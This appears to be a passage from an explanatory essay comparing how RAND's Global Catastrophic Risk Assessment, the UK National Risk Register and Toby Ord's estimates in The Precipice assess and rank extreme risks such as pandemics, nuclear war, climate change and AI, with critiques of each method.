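RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* avoids most of these problems because it does not combine its findings into a single ranking. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. RAND examined six: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. Asteroids and supervolcanoes were included because Congress specified them.

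Willis and colleagues reviewed the research on how likely each hazard is, what harm it could do, how the risk is changing and how good the evidence is. They considered deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and losses of human capability without converting these into a common unit. They judged that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes were steady and that the other four would or might grow over the next decade. They treated AI partly as a danger that could worsen the others, for example by making nuclear war or a pandemic more likely.

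This format suits a reader who has to plan for all six risks. It separates the well-measured frequency of asteroid impacts from the speculation about AI, whereas a single score would make both look equally precise. It also shows which risks are changing, which a ranking by maximum harm does not. When hazards interact, the reader doesn't have to decide, for example, whether an AI-designed pathogen counts as an AI disaster or a pandemic.

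Leaving the risks unranked is a weakness because budgets require an order. A department with money for one programme learns from RAND that four risks are growing, but not which to address first. If the experts who have studied the evidence refuse to weigh deaths against social collapse, officials who know less will do it instead, probably without stating their weights. RAND partly addresses this by recommending research to narrow the uncertainties and, where research can't, plans that would work across many possible futures. That is sensible advice when evidence is poor, but someone will still have to compare the risks later.

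### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. Its 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from strikes and floods to terrorist attacks and pandemics. For most of them, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible form of the event after setting aside highly unlikely variations. They score the scenario's likelihood and impact on five-band scales and place it on a matrix.

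For a pandemic, the scenario is a respiratory disease that infects half the population, with no measures to control it, and kills 2.5% of those infected, about 840,000 people. The register gives this a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. A more lethal disease is clearly possible, so this is not literally the worst case. A "reasonable" worst case lies somewhere inside the tail, much as a percentile does, but it has no fixed probability that would make scenarios for different risks comparable. A cautious team and a bold one could describe the same hazard at very different levels of severity and place it in different cells of the risk matrix.

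The bands also group very different risks together. The top impact band begins at only 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, and the lowest likelihood band includes everything below 0.2%. If the chances of the invented risks C and D were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of each over five years would fall in that lowest band. If deaths were in proportion to population, each would kill far more than 1,000 people in Britain. The two risks would therefore share a cell, although one is ten times as likely and the other kills twice as many people.

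These scales suit the register's purpose of helping hospitals, councils and emergency services prepare. A planner deciding how many beds or generators to provide can use a specific, demanding scenario more easily than an average over many possible outcomes. A disaster that destroyed the state would be useless to that planner as a target. The register is a poor guide to global priorities mainly because it covers only harm to the UK, over two years for malicious risks and five for others. The government analyses long-running dangers such as climate change and AI separately.

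The method has failed badly even for its own purpose. The 2017 edition estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza could cause up to 100 deaths in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people there. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and the assumption that planners should deal with the consequences of an outbreak instead of trying to stop its spread. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. A House of Lords committee had earlier objected that the two-year horizon the government then used was too short for extreme risks.

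The government has since lengthened the period over which it assesses non-malicious risks and begun to examine several scenarios for some of them. It still uses the reasonable worst case because planners in different services need a common basis. That is a good reason if planners treat the scenario as one test of their arrangements. The failure of 2020 came from treating it as a prediction, which left the country with the wrong plan for a disease with a different incubation period and different prospects for containment.

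### Ord's probabilities of existential catastrophe

Ord's table in *The Precipice* comes closest to a consistent ranking of extreme risks because it applies one threshold and one period to everything. These are his estimates for the next hundred years:

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
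| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With some further categories, including unforeseen dangers, Ord's total is one in six. He ranks risks by exceedance probability, so a nuclear war that killed three billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, which implies that he expected about one such war in 50 to become an existential catastrophe. Someone with the same beliefs who wanted to prevent billions of deaths would rank nuclear war much higher.

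Ord asked readers to treat his figures as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. The range is then about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. Nuclear war's range ends at 0.3%, below both, so AI and engineered pandemics remain the top two, provided that his estimates are no further off than he thinks.

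Ord's figure for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, and his figure for engineered pandemics is about 330 times theirs. The two are nearly equal for nuclear war. Part of the gap reflects Ord's definition, which covers more than extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 330-fold difference. Engineered pandemics would rank below nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures.

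Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that such estimates have little evidence behind them. Climate change is a good test because Ord examined the known ways in which warming might end humanity and found none that seemed likely to do so. Most of his one in 1,000 estimate therefore covers mechanisms that scientists have missed or misunderstood. Thorstad thinks these unspecified mechanisms are too weak a basis for the number. Ord's implicit reply, in his work with Hillerbrand and Sandberg on flawed calculations, is that the reassuring research on warming might itself be wrong. That possibility supports a figure above zero, but it doesn't establish whether the figure should be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. At the lower value, climate change would rank below supervolcanoes.

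The estimates also include the effect of precautions that Ord expected people to take. He wrote that the estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending stayed at their existing levels. Including future efforts is correct for a prediction, but it can mislead people who are deciding where to make those efforts. A danger may have a low figure because governments are expected to spend heavily to control it. If they spend less because the figure is low, the estimate no longer holds.

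Ord recommended allocating money by considering the table alongside how much progress extra work could make and how many people were already doing it. He also favoured early attention to dangers that might arrive soon, strike suddenly or give no smaller warning first. He treated war between great powers as a *risk factor*, meaning that it makes other catastrophes more likely, in this case by encouraging arms races and weakening cooperation. He guessed that it added more than one percentage point to the century's total risk, over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself. The table has no row for great-power war because it lists the ways in which humanity's future might end, but preventing such a war could lower several of the listed risks at once.
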